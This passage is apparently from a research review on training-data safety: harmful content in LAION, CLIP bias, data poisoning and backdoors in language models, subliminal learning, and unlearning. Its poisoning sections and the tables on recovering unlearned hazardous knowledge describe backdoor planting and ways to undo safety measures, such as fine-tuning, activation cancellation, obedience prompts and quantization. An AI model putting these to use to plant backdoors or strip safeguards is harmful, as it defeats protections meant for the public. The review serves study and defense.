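These results are about capability. None of the researchers tested whether models trained on unfiltered text produced more abuse or knew more about weapons. The five filters that Mohri and colleagues compared select for language and quality, so a page of clear, accurate instructions for something dangerous could pass them all.

Average loss is also a poor guide to such differences. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but notes that it doesn't depend on the later stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and to be harmless. Mohri and colleagues didn't post-train their models, and they acknowledge that later stages might require more careful choices of pretraining data. The average also hides differences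 between subjects. Rathi and Radford found that removing medical text had a greater effect on larger models, so the choice of data mattered more for medical knowledge as scale increased.

Junk text is also different from false text. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model trained on enough documents naming Copenhagen as the capital of France would learn that error, but they argue that Common Crawl contains relatively little such text. To check, they searched it for documents about MMLU questions in four subjects and had an AI model judge whether each document supported or contradicted the correct answer. They found an average of 2.03 supporting and 0.14 contradicting documents per question for astronomy, and 5.89 and zero for world religions.

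They also work out that a filter improves a model's answer to a question only if it removes a larger share of the documents with wrong answers than of those with the right one. A quality filter may not do this, because false pages can be as well written as true ones. Their search covered text from before 2023, most of which people had not put online to mislead a model, so it provides little evidence about documents planted for that purpose.

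## Does scale dilute the harm that bad data does?

Scale dilutes only some kinds of harm. Random junk does less damage to a model's general ability when it makes up a smaller share of the training data. But in experiments from 2025, about 250 planted documents gave a model a hidden fault whether it had 600 million parameters or 13 billion. The LAION collection of captioned images also did not become cleaner as it grew.

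"Dilution" can mean three things. The harmful share of a dataset might shrink as the dataset grows, each harmful item might have less effect on a larger model, or the finished model might behave less harmfully. One can happen without the others. For example, a few hundred planted documents are a tiny share of a huge dataset, but a model may still learn from them.

### Did the share of hateful captions shrink?

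*On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of two LAION datasets was harmful, partly to challenge the ALIGN paper's claim that scale makes up for noise. Both datasets come from Common Crawl. LAION-400M has about 400 million captioned images, and LAION-2B-en has 2.3 billion.

They sampled 3.2 million captions from the smaller dataset and 12.8 million from the larger one. Pysentimiento, an open-source classifier, gave each caption $i$ three probabilities: that it was hateful ($h_i$), that it targeted specific people ($g_i$) and that it was aggressive ($a_i$). The Hate Content Rate is the percentage of the $N$ captions with at least one probability above a threshold $t$:

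$$\text{HCR}(t) = \frac{100}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left(\max(h_i, g_i, a_i) > t\right)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 for a caption that meets the condition and 0 otherwise. At a threshold of 0.5, the rate was 0.298 percent in LAION-400M and 0.344 percent in LAION-2B-en, a rise of about 15 percent. Birhane and colleagues report a more cautious increase of about 12 percent because they compare the top of the 95 percent confidence interval for the smaller dataset (0.304) with the bottom of the interval for the larger one (0.341). The larger dataset had the higher rate at every threshold. At the 0.5 threshold, the number of flagged captions grew from about 1.2 million to about 8 million.

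The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, however. LAION's makers used a CLIP model to score how well each image matched its caption, and they lowered the minimum score from 0.3 to 0.28 for the larger dataset. Birhane and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for the rise. Another possible explanation is that the collectors had to draw on worse parts of Common Crawl. If the filter had not been loosened, the harmful share might have stayed the same as the dataset grew, but dilution would require that share to fall.

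The classifier also makes mistakes. Two of the paper's example captions, a joke that someone should tell a man to burn his trousers and an advert for a personalised T-shirt, both score above 0.5 on one of the three measures. Because the classifier flagged so few captions, a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand would account for about a third of the captions it flagged in LAION-400M. Errors at the same rate in both datasets can't explain the rise, but errors could explain some of it if the larger dataset had a larger share of text that the classifier tends to misclassify, such as shop listings.

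Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues acknowledge in *Into the LAION's Den* (2023), a companion audit, that they knew of no research on how well the Pysentimiento classifier performs on different varieties of English or particular topics. They ask others to repeat the measurement with different classifiers.

#### What the image filter missed

The companion audit also tested LAION's own safety filter, a classifier that scores each image from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe). LAION's makers recommended 0.5 as the cut-off. The classifier uses only the image, and its scores correlated weakly (0.227) with the hatefulness of the captions.

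Among images that the filter flagged as unsafe, about 6 percent had captions that were probably hateful, compared with 0.24 percent among the rest. But the filter flagged few images, and the overall rate was 0.344 percent, which implies that about 70 percent of the hateful captions would remain after filtering. Some of these captions described sexual violence against women but accompanied inoffensive pictures.

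Birhane and colleagues recommend filtering images and captions together. They also want dataset makers to publish the raw scores so that each developer can choose a threshold. A model that illustrates children's stories, for instance, needs a stricter threshold than a model that produces stock photographs.

### Did models trained on more data behave better?

Birhane and colleagues tested whether training on the larger dataset made models behave more harmfully. They used the Chicago Face Dataset, which has photographs of 597 people in the same grey T-shirt. All consented, were paid and stated their own race and gender. The models came from OpenCLIP, a public collection that includes the same architectures trained on each LAION dataset.

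A model chose the best match for each photograph from eight labels: "human being", "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". OpenAI had used the last seven in its own test of CLIP.

The 2023 audit reports results for ViT-L-14, the largest architecture available for both datasets. With the larger dataset, the share of photographs labelled "human being" fell from 18.6 to 9.4 percent. The share labelled "criminal" rose from 14 to 77 percent for Black men and from 21 to 41 percent for Black women. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 73.9 to 75.4 percent, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would have seen an improvement.

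*The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to 14 models. Only three architectures were available for both LAION-400M and LAION-2B-en, so the evidence about dataset size comes from three comparisons. The table gives the share of each group that models trained on each dataset labelled "criminal". The LAION-400M figures appear to average two versions of each model, so they differ slightly from the 2023 figures.

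| Group | ViT-B-16 (150 million parameters) | ViT-B-32 (151 million) | ViT-L-14 (428 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 89% → 49% | 99% → 80% | 12% → 77% |
| Latino men | 84% → 38% | 98% → 51% | 2% → 71% |
| White men | 63% → 27% | 89% → 33% | 8% → 61% |
| Asian men | 42% → 10% | 89% → 10% | 0% → 29% |
| Black women | 44% → 33% | 81% → 8% | 21% → 41% |
| Latina women | 21% → 14% | 16% → 1% | 4% → 39% |
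| White women | 13% → 21% | 9% → 1% | 2% → 23% |
| Asian women | 7% → 2% | 11% → 0% | 0% → 7% |

More data made the large model much worse on this measure and the two small ones mostly better. The small models also labelled every group "human being" more often. Birhane and colleagues conclude that the effect of a larger dataset depends on the size of the model. That would be worrying, since developers keep building larger models, but results from a single large architecture aren't enough to establish a trend.

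The large model's other labels complicate the result. For Black men, the model replaced one insulting label with another, as "criminal" rose by 63 points while "suspicious person" fell by 65 and "human being" hardly changed. The overall fall in "human being" came from women, with drops of 56 points for white women, 41 for Latina women and 15 for Black women. For Asian men, that label rose by 50 points.

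ViT-B-32, one of the small models that improved, labelled fewer people "criminal" after training on more data, but the gap between the rates for Black and white men grew from 10 points to 46. Whether its bias shrank depends on whether bias is measured by the number of these labels or by the racial gap.

The eight labels force an unrealistic choice, because people rarely caption a portrait "a photo of a human being". Birhane and colleagues concede that someone could easily reverse the results by choosing other labels, another wording or another architecture. The models also differed in batch size and length of training, which the researchers couldn't control. Their more modest conclusion, that a larger dataset doesn't reliably remove this kind of bias, is well supported.

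#### Other studies of bias and dataset size

Other groups' results mostly agree with that conclusion. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, studied the human habit of judging character from a face and found that CLIP models trained on larger datasets had biases structured more like people's. More data can therefore teach a model subtler prejudices.

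*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) looked for the source of such biases in the data. The researchers used automatic tools to label the perceived gender and race of nearly 200 million people in LAION-400M's images, then counted how often men and women appeared with particular words in the captions. A simple linear formula based on these counts predicted 60 to 70 percent of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion models. If a model's bias mostly follows these associations between gender and caption words, ten times as many images with the same associations should produce about the same bias.

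Girrbach and colleagues also cite Al Sahili and colleagues, who found stronger gender and racial skew in OpenCLIP models trained on the larger LAION dataset. That test was independent, but it compared the same two datasets, so it has the same problem with the looser filter.

*DataComp* (2023), a project that compared ways of selecting image-text data, reports that its models classified faces as non-human at most 0.1 percent of the time in any group. This isn't a clear counterexample, because the LAION models almost never chose the animal labels either. They failed by choosing "criminal" and "suspicious person", which describe humans.

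### Does each bad document matter less to a larger model?

Researchers can test the effect of individual documents more cleanly by planting them on purpose, which is called data poisoning. They usually assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, so attacks would become harder as models grew and trained on more text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that scale did not dilute the harm from poisoned data. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training data. The documents taught the model a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Here the trigger made the model produce gibberish,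 which is easy to measure and not very dangerous.

A hundred poisoned documents weren't enough, but 250 worked reliably at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. The largest model was about as badly affected as the smallest, despite training on over 20 times as much clean text. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they planted examples in fine-tuning data, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

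Clean text probably does little to counteract a backdoor because it doesn't contain the trigger, and so doesn't teach the model to respond to the trigger differently. Larger models also learn more from each example, which may offset whatever dilution there is.

A few documents can teach a model a single odd behavior, but apparently not a broad subject like medicine. Rathi and Radford's filters must have missed some medical text, yet they became more effective as models grew.

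#### When the share matters after all

General damage does depend on the share of bad text. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures it as the relative increase in a model's perplexity on clean text when a fraction $\epsilon$ of its training data is corrupted:

$$\Delta(\epsilon) = \frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}(\epsilon)}{P_{\text{clean}}} - 1$$

In its experiments, $\Delta$ followed an approximate power law in $\epsilon$, though the exact relationship also depended on training length. So a fixed amount of corrupted text should do less general damage in a larger dataset, which fits Mohri and colleagues' finding that large models tolerate a lot of junk data. But a developer could see no change in average loss and still have a model with a working backdoor.

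In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested a kind of harm between a narrow backdoor and general damage. They planted text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, and measured how often models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters preferred the favoured company.

Planted text made up a fixed share of the data, not a fixed number of documents, so larger models saw more of it. But each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so models that saw similar amounts can still be compared.

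| Model size | Planted share | Planted tokens | Change in preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | +11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | +18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | +17.6 points |

About the same amount of planted text had about the same effect, although one model was 11 times larger and trained on 11 times as much data. The match was less close with 500,000 to 600,000 planted tokens, which shifted preference by 16.0 points in a 150-million-parameter model and by 11.2 points in the largest model. Still, the amount of planted text predicts these results better than its share of the training data does, as Souly and colleagues found for backdoors.

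#### What survives post-training

Graf and colleagues then gave every model the same post-training, which contained no planted text. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40 percent of the shift in preference, while the two largest kept less than 15 percent. Scale did reduce this kind of influence, but only after post-training.

A backdoor may be harder to remove, since ordinary post-training data doesn't contain the trigger. Souly and colleagues found that further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They didn't test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training, and they describe earlier evidence as inconclusive. Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that gibberish backdoors survived post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors were more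 likely to persist in larger models, but they added those backdoors after pretraining.

### Traits that pass through filtered data

Counting harmful items works only if someone can recognise them. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that appears unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, for example, and have it continue sequences of random numbers. They keep only the answers that consist entirely of correctly formatted numbers, and fine-tune a "student" model on them. The student then says "cat" more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

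Any content filter would measure the harmful share of this dataset as zero. But Cloud and colleagues found that the student picks up the teacher's trait only if both come from the same original model. The numbers reflect small peculiarities of the teacher rather than a message about cats that any reader could learn, and these peculiarities affect a student only if it starts from nearly the same parameters. The risk is therefore greatest for a developer who trains new versions of a model on text that an earlier version wrote.

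Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile. They repeated the experiment on open-weight models with LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves each original parameter matrix $W_0$ unchanged and trains a small addition to it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank $r$ limits how complex the addition $BA$ can be, and $\alpha$ controls its strength. The trait passed on best at intermediate ranks and disappeared when all the parameters were fine-tuned. In one test with Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, the share of answers naming wolves rose from 8.9 percent to 50.4 percent at rank 32, but was only 10.3 percent at rank 512.

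The effect also depended on the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a user's message. When Nief and colleagues removed the system prompt the rank-32 student had seen during fine-tuning, the share of wolf answers fell to 12.9 percent.

These results suggest that subliminal learning is less likely to be a general danger in pretraining, which changes all of a model's parameters. It's unclear whether they apply to commercial models, because Cloud and colleagues saw the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service works. The students also trained only on the teacher's numbers, so the experiments didn't test whether a large amount of other data would dilute the trait.

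If filtering the text can't remove such a trait, a developer can try to alter the teacher model while it generates the data. *The Balloon Effect* (2026) identifies the parts of a model that put the trait into its output. In a test with one model, one pair of traits and one type of data, altering those parts during generation reduced the transfer by 46 to 52 percent compared with altering a random set of the same size.

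## Does unlearning remove knowledge from a trained model?

Unlearning usually does not remove knowledge from a trained model. It can stop the model from answering questions about a chosen subject, but researchers have recovered most of the knowledge by fine-tuning the model, compressing it or finding the right prompt. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey of work up to mid-2026, reports that none of the methods it reviewed reliably makes a model equivalent to one trained without the data.

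### Exact and approximate unlearning

Filtering happens before training, so it can't help a developer who discovers a problem in a finished model or receives a request to delete someone's data. The ideal remedy would be exact unlearning, which gives the same result as retraining without the unwanted data. The obvious method is to retrain the model from scratch. Pretraining Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, took more than 184,000 GPU-hours according to *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023), and a developer would have to repeat that work for each new request. *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that takes less compute, in which a developer divides the data among several models and retrains only those that saw the unwanted records. (This is not the Anthropic team that filtered text about weapons.) The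 method works best for a few known records. Hazardous biology is scattered over so many documents that a developer would probably have to retrain nearly all the models.

Exact unlearning may still become practical for some purposes. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) proposes exact deletion for language models with billions of parameters. But nearly all the work on large models is on approximate unlearning, which only has to come close to the result of retraining. Nobody knows how the retrained model would behave without training it, which is what the developer wanted to avoid. So researchers usually check something easier, such as whether the model still answers questions about the subject.

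### Making a model forget Harry Potter

Eldan and Russinovich, both at Microsoft, tried to make Llama 2 7B forget the Harry Potter books. The simplest approach is gradient ascent, which reverses training by penalising the model for predicting the unwanted text correctly. They explain that this works badly for a novel because most of its words have nothing to do with the plot. Penalising the model for completing "Hello. My name is" with "Harry" would mainly damage its ability to predict how people introduce themselves. And a model that learns not to name Ron as Harry's best friend will instead name Hermione, who is also a character in the books.

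They asked what a model that had never read the books would predict at each point, and trained Llama to predict that. To estimate it, they first trained a copy of the model further on the books. Words that this "reinforced" copy predicted more strongly than before were probably connected with Harry Potter, so they lowered the scores of those words:

$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{baseline}} - \alpha\,\text{ReLU}(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{baseline}})$$

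Each $v$ is a list of scores for every possible next token, ReLU keeps only the increases, and $\alpha$ was 5. They also had GPT-4 list about 1,500 names and expressions from the books with neutral substitutes, such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch". They took the baseline scores from the text with these substitutions made, then fine-tuned the model to give the resulting neutral predictions on the original text.

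The last step of the method took about one GPU-hour. On 300 prompts about the Harry Potter books, the model's familiarity score fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while its results on seven standard tests fell by at most 2.6 percentage points. When asked to complete a sentence about Harry Potter's two best friends, the model wrote about a talking cat and a dragon. According to the paper's abstract, the method "effectively erases the original text from the model's memory".

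They were more careful in their conclusion, where they warned that tests based on prompts could miss knowledge that someone might extract in other ways. They released the model so that others could try. They also doubted that the method would work as well on textbooks, which have fewer distinctive names and more abstract ideas.

Others soon found that the unlearned model retained knowledge of Harry Potter. *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) argued that removing this knowledge was harder than Eldan and Russinovich had reported. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) showed that the model readily identified Harry, Dumbledore and Snape when questioned in Russian.

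Chen and colleagues tested the same model on 35 questions that it and the original Llama had answered differently. They scored each reply by how much of the correct answer it contained. The original model scored 0.973 and the unlearned one 0.568. A prompt telling the unlearned model to be completely obedient raised its score to 0.779, recovering about half of the loss. The sample is small, and it leaves out questions that the unlearned model could still answer without help.

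### How RMU works

RMU changes a model's internal activity instead of giving it new words to predict. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a model on two kinds of text to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\lVert M_u(t_f) - c\,\mathbf{u} \rVert^2}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\underbrace{\lVert M_u(t_r) - M_0(t_r) \rVert^2}_{\text{retain}}$$

averaged over all the tokens. $M_u(t)$ is the activity at one chosen layer when the updated model reads a token $t$, and $M_0(t)$ is the original model's activity at the same point. For a token $t_f$ from hazardous text, the first term pushes the activity towards a random direction $\mathbf{u}$, scaled up by a number $c$. Later layers can't make sense of the result. For a token $t_r$ from other text, the second term keeps the activity where it was, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two.

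The hazardous text consisted of passages from GitHub about cyberattacks and biology papers used as sources for the WMDP questions. The other text came from Wikipedia. Li and colleagues did not try to remove chemistry knowledge because they weren't sure the benefit would justify the loss of general ability. The table gives their results in percent, before and after unlearning. Guessing would score 25 percent on every test.

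| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Earlier methods did much worse. The most effective of the three that Li and colleagues tried on Zephyr-7B reduced the biology score only to 43.8 percent, and it also lowered the MMLU score to 51.2 percent.

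Li and colleagues also looked for knowledge hidden in the unlearned model. Simple classifiers trained on its internal activity could identify the right answers only slightly more often than chance. An automated search for a jailbreak got the original Yi-34B to answer two test questions in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned version was still producing gibberish after 2,500. They took the classifier result as a sign that RMU did more than superficially hide the information. But they also pointed out that RMU changes only three layers, and so "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

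### How easily the knowledge came back

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tried to recover the biology knowledge from the unlearned Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had published. For comparison, they trained two more versions of Zephyr. They trained one with negative preference optimisation (NPO), a gentler relative of gradient ascent that makes unwanted answers less likely than they were in the original model. They used direct preference optimisation to train the other simply to refuse.

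They counted unlearning as a failure if anyone could restore a significant part of the lost accuracy, either without changing the model's parameters or by training it on data that had little or nothing to do with the removed knowledge. The table shows accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, on which the original model scored 64.4 percent.

| Attempt to recover the knowledge | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
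|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Fine-tuning on 5 hazardous examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 harmless examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Cancelling part of the internal activity | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| A prompt found by automated search | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Deleting a few of the parameters | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |

Ten harmless examples can't teach a model the answers to more than a thousand questions about dangerous biology, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the model. RMU, the method designed to remove hazardous knowledge, was easier to undo than ordinary refusal training in every one of these tests. NPO was the hardest to undo, but it damaged general ability more than RMU did, leaving the model with an MMLU score of 52.1 percent compared with 57.1 for RMU.

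For RMU, cancelling part of the activity fully restored the score without changing the parameters. This may be because RMU chooses its random direction once and keeps it throughout fine-tuning, as the post *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* points out. RMU therefore disturbs the model's activity in a similar way on all hazardous text, and someone who identifies the disturbance can subtract it.

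The prompt result is the most relevant to the claim that unlearning would protect a closed model even after a jailbreak. Łucki and colleagues optimised a prompt on six questions, and it worked on many others. But they had full access to the model while searching for the prompt, and customers of a closed model don't have that access. The prompts also restored the ability to answer multiple-choice questions better than the ability to converse. Models that could converse again often gave wrong answers with great confidence, so a recovered test score doesn't necessarily mean that the model could help an attacker.

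Che and colleagues tested a wider range of attacks in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025). Five changed only the input, and six tampered with the model itself. They could undo every unlearning method they tried, and fine-tuning was especially effective at this. They argue that tampering is a useful test for closed models too, because it can give a developer some idea of how a model would respond to prompts nobody has thought of yet.

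### Did the tests teach the knowledge they recovered?

One objection to tests based on fine-tuning is that they may teach the model the knowledge again instead of detecting what remained. Whether relearning a subject from a hundred examples is fast depends on how many the same model would have needed if it had never learned the subject. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) raise this problem and present a test that avoids it.

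Deeb and Roger's test uses facts that can't be inferred from one another. Knowing when one war began, for example, doesn't help with working out when the World Health Organization was founded. They first had a model unlearn a set of these facts, then fine-tuned it on four fifths of them (628 facts) and tested it on the remaining 157. Since the model can't infer the second group from the first, any improvement on the second group must come from knowledge it still had after unlearning.

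They also give a formal definition of removal. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, $\theta$ the parameters after training and $U(\theta)$ the parameters after unlearning. The information is gone only if

$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning had removed that fact, the parameters would look no different, apart from chance, than if the correct answer had been 1949.

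Deeb and Roger tested RMU and two other unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B, using historical dates, general-knowledge questions and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. They measured the recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts after fine-tuning, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. The recovery rate was at least 88 percent for every method. Even when they strengthened RMU until the model's accuracy on knowledge it was meant to keep fell to the level of guessing, fine-tuning recovered most of the forgotten historical dates.

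The recovery rate slightly understates how well unlearning worked because it counts lucky guesses as recovered knowledge. If the original model scored 60 percent on four-choice questions, a model with no knowledge would have a recovery rate of 42 percent, and a rate of 88 percent would mean that about four fifths of the original model's knowledge had survived.

One set of facts did seem to disappear. Deeb and Roger invented people with random birthdays, taught the birthdays to the model by fine-tuning, and then had the model unlearn them. Two of the three unlearning methods had recovery rates below 35 percent. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31.2 percent after the fine-tuning used to test recovery, so these two methods had removed nearly everything the test could detect. The third method, RMU, still had a high recovery rate. Knowledge from a short round of fine-tuning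 may be more superficial and easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining. Benchmarks with invented facts, such as TOFU, therefore look too optimistic as a guide to removing real hazardous knowledge.

The test could also miss knowledge that remains in a model. If an unlearning method hid each fact in a separate part of the model, fine-tuning on some facts might not reveal the others. Deeb and Roger built one model that hid selected birthdays while keeping others. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy on the hidden ones from 35 to 83 percent, but they caution that more natural examples might behave differently. The test also needs separate facts, so it can't show whether a model has lost a skill such as programming.

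### Compression can undo unlearning by accident

Developers often compress models by quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer bits so that the model can run on cheaper hardware. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that quantization can bring back forgotten text even when nobody is trying to recover it. After unlearning with methods designed to preserve general ability, models retained an average of 21 percent of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. Compressing them to 4 bits raised that to 83 percent.

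The reason is rounding. Quantization replaces each parameter $w$ with the nearest multiple of a step size $\Delta$:

$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \text{Round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

where $N$ is the number of bits. Suppose the largest parameter in a group is 200. With 4 bits the step is 25, so every value between −12.5 and 12.5 becomes zero. With 8 bits, only values between about −0.78 and 0.78 do. Unlearning methods change parameters very little, in order to protect the model's other abilities. Coarse rounding therefore often gives the original and unlearned models the same parameters, and the compressed model knows what the original knew.

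Zhang and colleagues used the Harry Potter novels for one of their tests. The table shows how closely each model's continuations matched the real text, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the novels | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Gradient ascent with a penalty for other changes | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO with the same penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
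| Trained without the novels | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |

The last row makes this stronger evidence than a recovery test alone. At full precision, both unlearned models look almost exactly like the model that was never trained on the novels. When quantized to 4 bits, that model hardly changes, but the unlearned models can again reproduce much of the text. Quantization involves no further training on the books, so the models can't have learned the text from it.

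Larger changes to the parameters help, but they reduce the model's abilities. Zhang and colleagues updated only the parts of the model most involved in the unwanted text, and made much larger updates to those parts. With gradient ascent, this kept the 4-bit score at 16.4. With another variant, the text stayed forgotten, but the model's score on a test of factual questions fell from 6.7 to zero.

### Why ordinary tests missed the hidden knowledge

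Most tests of unlearning examine only a model's outputs. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* concludes that the main benchmarks, including TOFU and WMDP, are good at detecting whether a model has stopped giving answers but can't certify that it has lost the knowledge. Li and colleagues also examined internal activity, but RMU scrambles that activity whenever the model processes hazardous text. A classifier will therefore find little there, even if the parameters could still produce the answer without the disturbance.

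Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) show in *TULIP* how a model can have an answer it doesn't give. They took one model that had learned TOFU's invented authors and another that had learned only some of them. The second model predicted the right words about the missing authors 61 percent of the time, mostly because many words in an answer are easy to guess. When they copied the first model's internal activity at a single layer into the second, the second predicted every word correctly. The copied activity must already have contained the answer, and the remaining layers only had to turn it into a word. If an unlearning method damages only those later layers, the model will fail a test of its answers even though its earlier layers still compute them.

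Gradient ascent has a related weakness. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, it moves the model's weights along a new path, rather than back along the path of the original training as its name suggests, and leaves most of the model's internal representations intact.

More thorough prompting can find some of the knowledge that ordinary tests miss, though how much depends on the unlearning method. In the audit by Chen and colleagues, one version of Llama 3 had learned to say it knew nothing about 30 famous people. Demanding obedience in the prompt raised its score from 0.456 to 0.805, slightly above the original model's 0.794. When they used gradient ascent to unlearn the same people, their best attempt at prompting raised the score only from 0.274 to 0.538. The scores are rough, since several other models scored higher after "unlearning" than the original had. But they suggest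 that teaching a model to claim ignorance is an especially weak way to make it forget.

### Do newer methods last longer?

Some unlearning methods work, at least against the attacks their designers had in mind. TULIP, the method that Kim and colleagues built on their experiment, finds the layer where each answer has formed and changes the model up to that layer. They scored it on TOFU with a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with one that never learned about the authors to be forgotten. A high p-value means the test detected no clear difference between the two. When Llama 3.1 8B had to forget 10 percent of the authors, TULIP scored 0.72, RMU 0.04 and NPO zero.

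Kim and colleagues also report that TULIP withstands reworded questions and quantization. This answers two of the earlier criticisms, but fine-tuning was the most effective attack in other studies. In addition, models learn TOFU's facts through fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found that this can make removal look easier than it is.

Other researchers have designed unlearning methods specifically to resist relearning through fine-tuning. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists one by Fan and colleagues that looks for parameters that can change slightly without bringing the knowledge back. Łucki and colleagues note that an earlier method, TAR, stops some fine-tuning attacks but has no effect on others. Deeb and Roger tested another earlier method, RepNoise, and recovered as much knowledge by fine-tuning the treated model as by fine-tuning the original, although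 they had to search through many more training settings.

Results from a smaller set of experiments are somewhat more favorable to unlearning. The LessWrong post *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* describes an attempt to undo six unlearning methods by cancelling part of the models' internal activity, much as Łucki and colleagues had done. This recovered some of the knowledge for four of the methods, including NPO, for which it restored 64 percent of the lost score. There was no confirmed recovery for the other two, one of which was a version of NPO with an addition designed to make unlearning survive later fine-tuning. The results at least show that methods differ in how well they hide knowledge.

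### When is hiding the knowledge enough?

Whether these failures matter depends on the purpose of unlearning and on who has the model. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) distinguish methods that aim to remove knowledge from those, including RMU, that aim only to suppress it. They suggest that suppression may be enough for harmful knowledge but that data-protection law may require real removal. European law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and a model that still contains the data might not comply even if it never outputs them.

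*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It considers suppression enough for copyright, where the danger is that a model will reproduce protected text, but holds that personal data needs something stronger. For hazardous knowledge and backdoors, it considers only true forgetting a meaningful defence, because attackers will try hard to get around anything less.

Much of this disagreement comes from different assumptions about access. A company that runs a closed model can combine suppression with monitoring, and attackers can't fine-tune the model unless the company lets them. Deeb and Roger accept that safety may only require making information hard enough to reach, but they still prefer removal as a goal because developers have repeatedly overestimated how well their models resist jailbreaks. If anyone can download the model, suppressing hazardous knowledge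 offers little protection, since a handful of examples may be enough to reverse it.

Even for copyright, a developer has to test the version of the model that people will use. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, unlearning worked at full precision, but the novels came back when the model was compressed to 4 bits. A company that tested the model only before compressing it would have missed the problem.

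### A dispute about the word

By 2026, researchers were also arguing about whether to call these methods "unlearning". *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) studies how reversible the methods are. *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) argues for keeping the word for deleting a specified dataset and judging success by comparison with a model retrained without that data. Both papers are in the programme of ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) calls for a similar distinction.

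RMU would not qualify under the stricter definition. Li and colleagues wanted to suppress a whole field of hazardous knowledge using a sample of relevant text, and they never had a complete list of the documents the model had learned it from. Without that list, nobody can do the retraining that the definition requires for comparison. Deeb and Roger had made a more modest request in 2024, asking anyone who proposes a new method to state whether it is meant to remove information or make it harder to reach.

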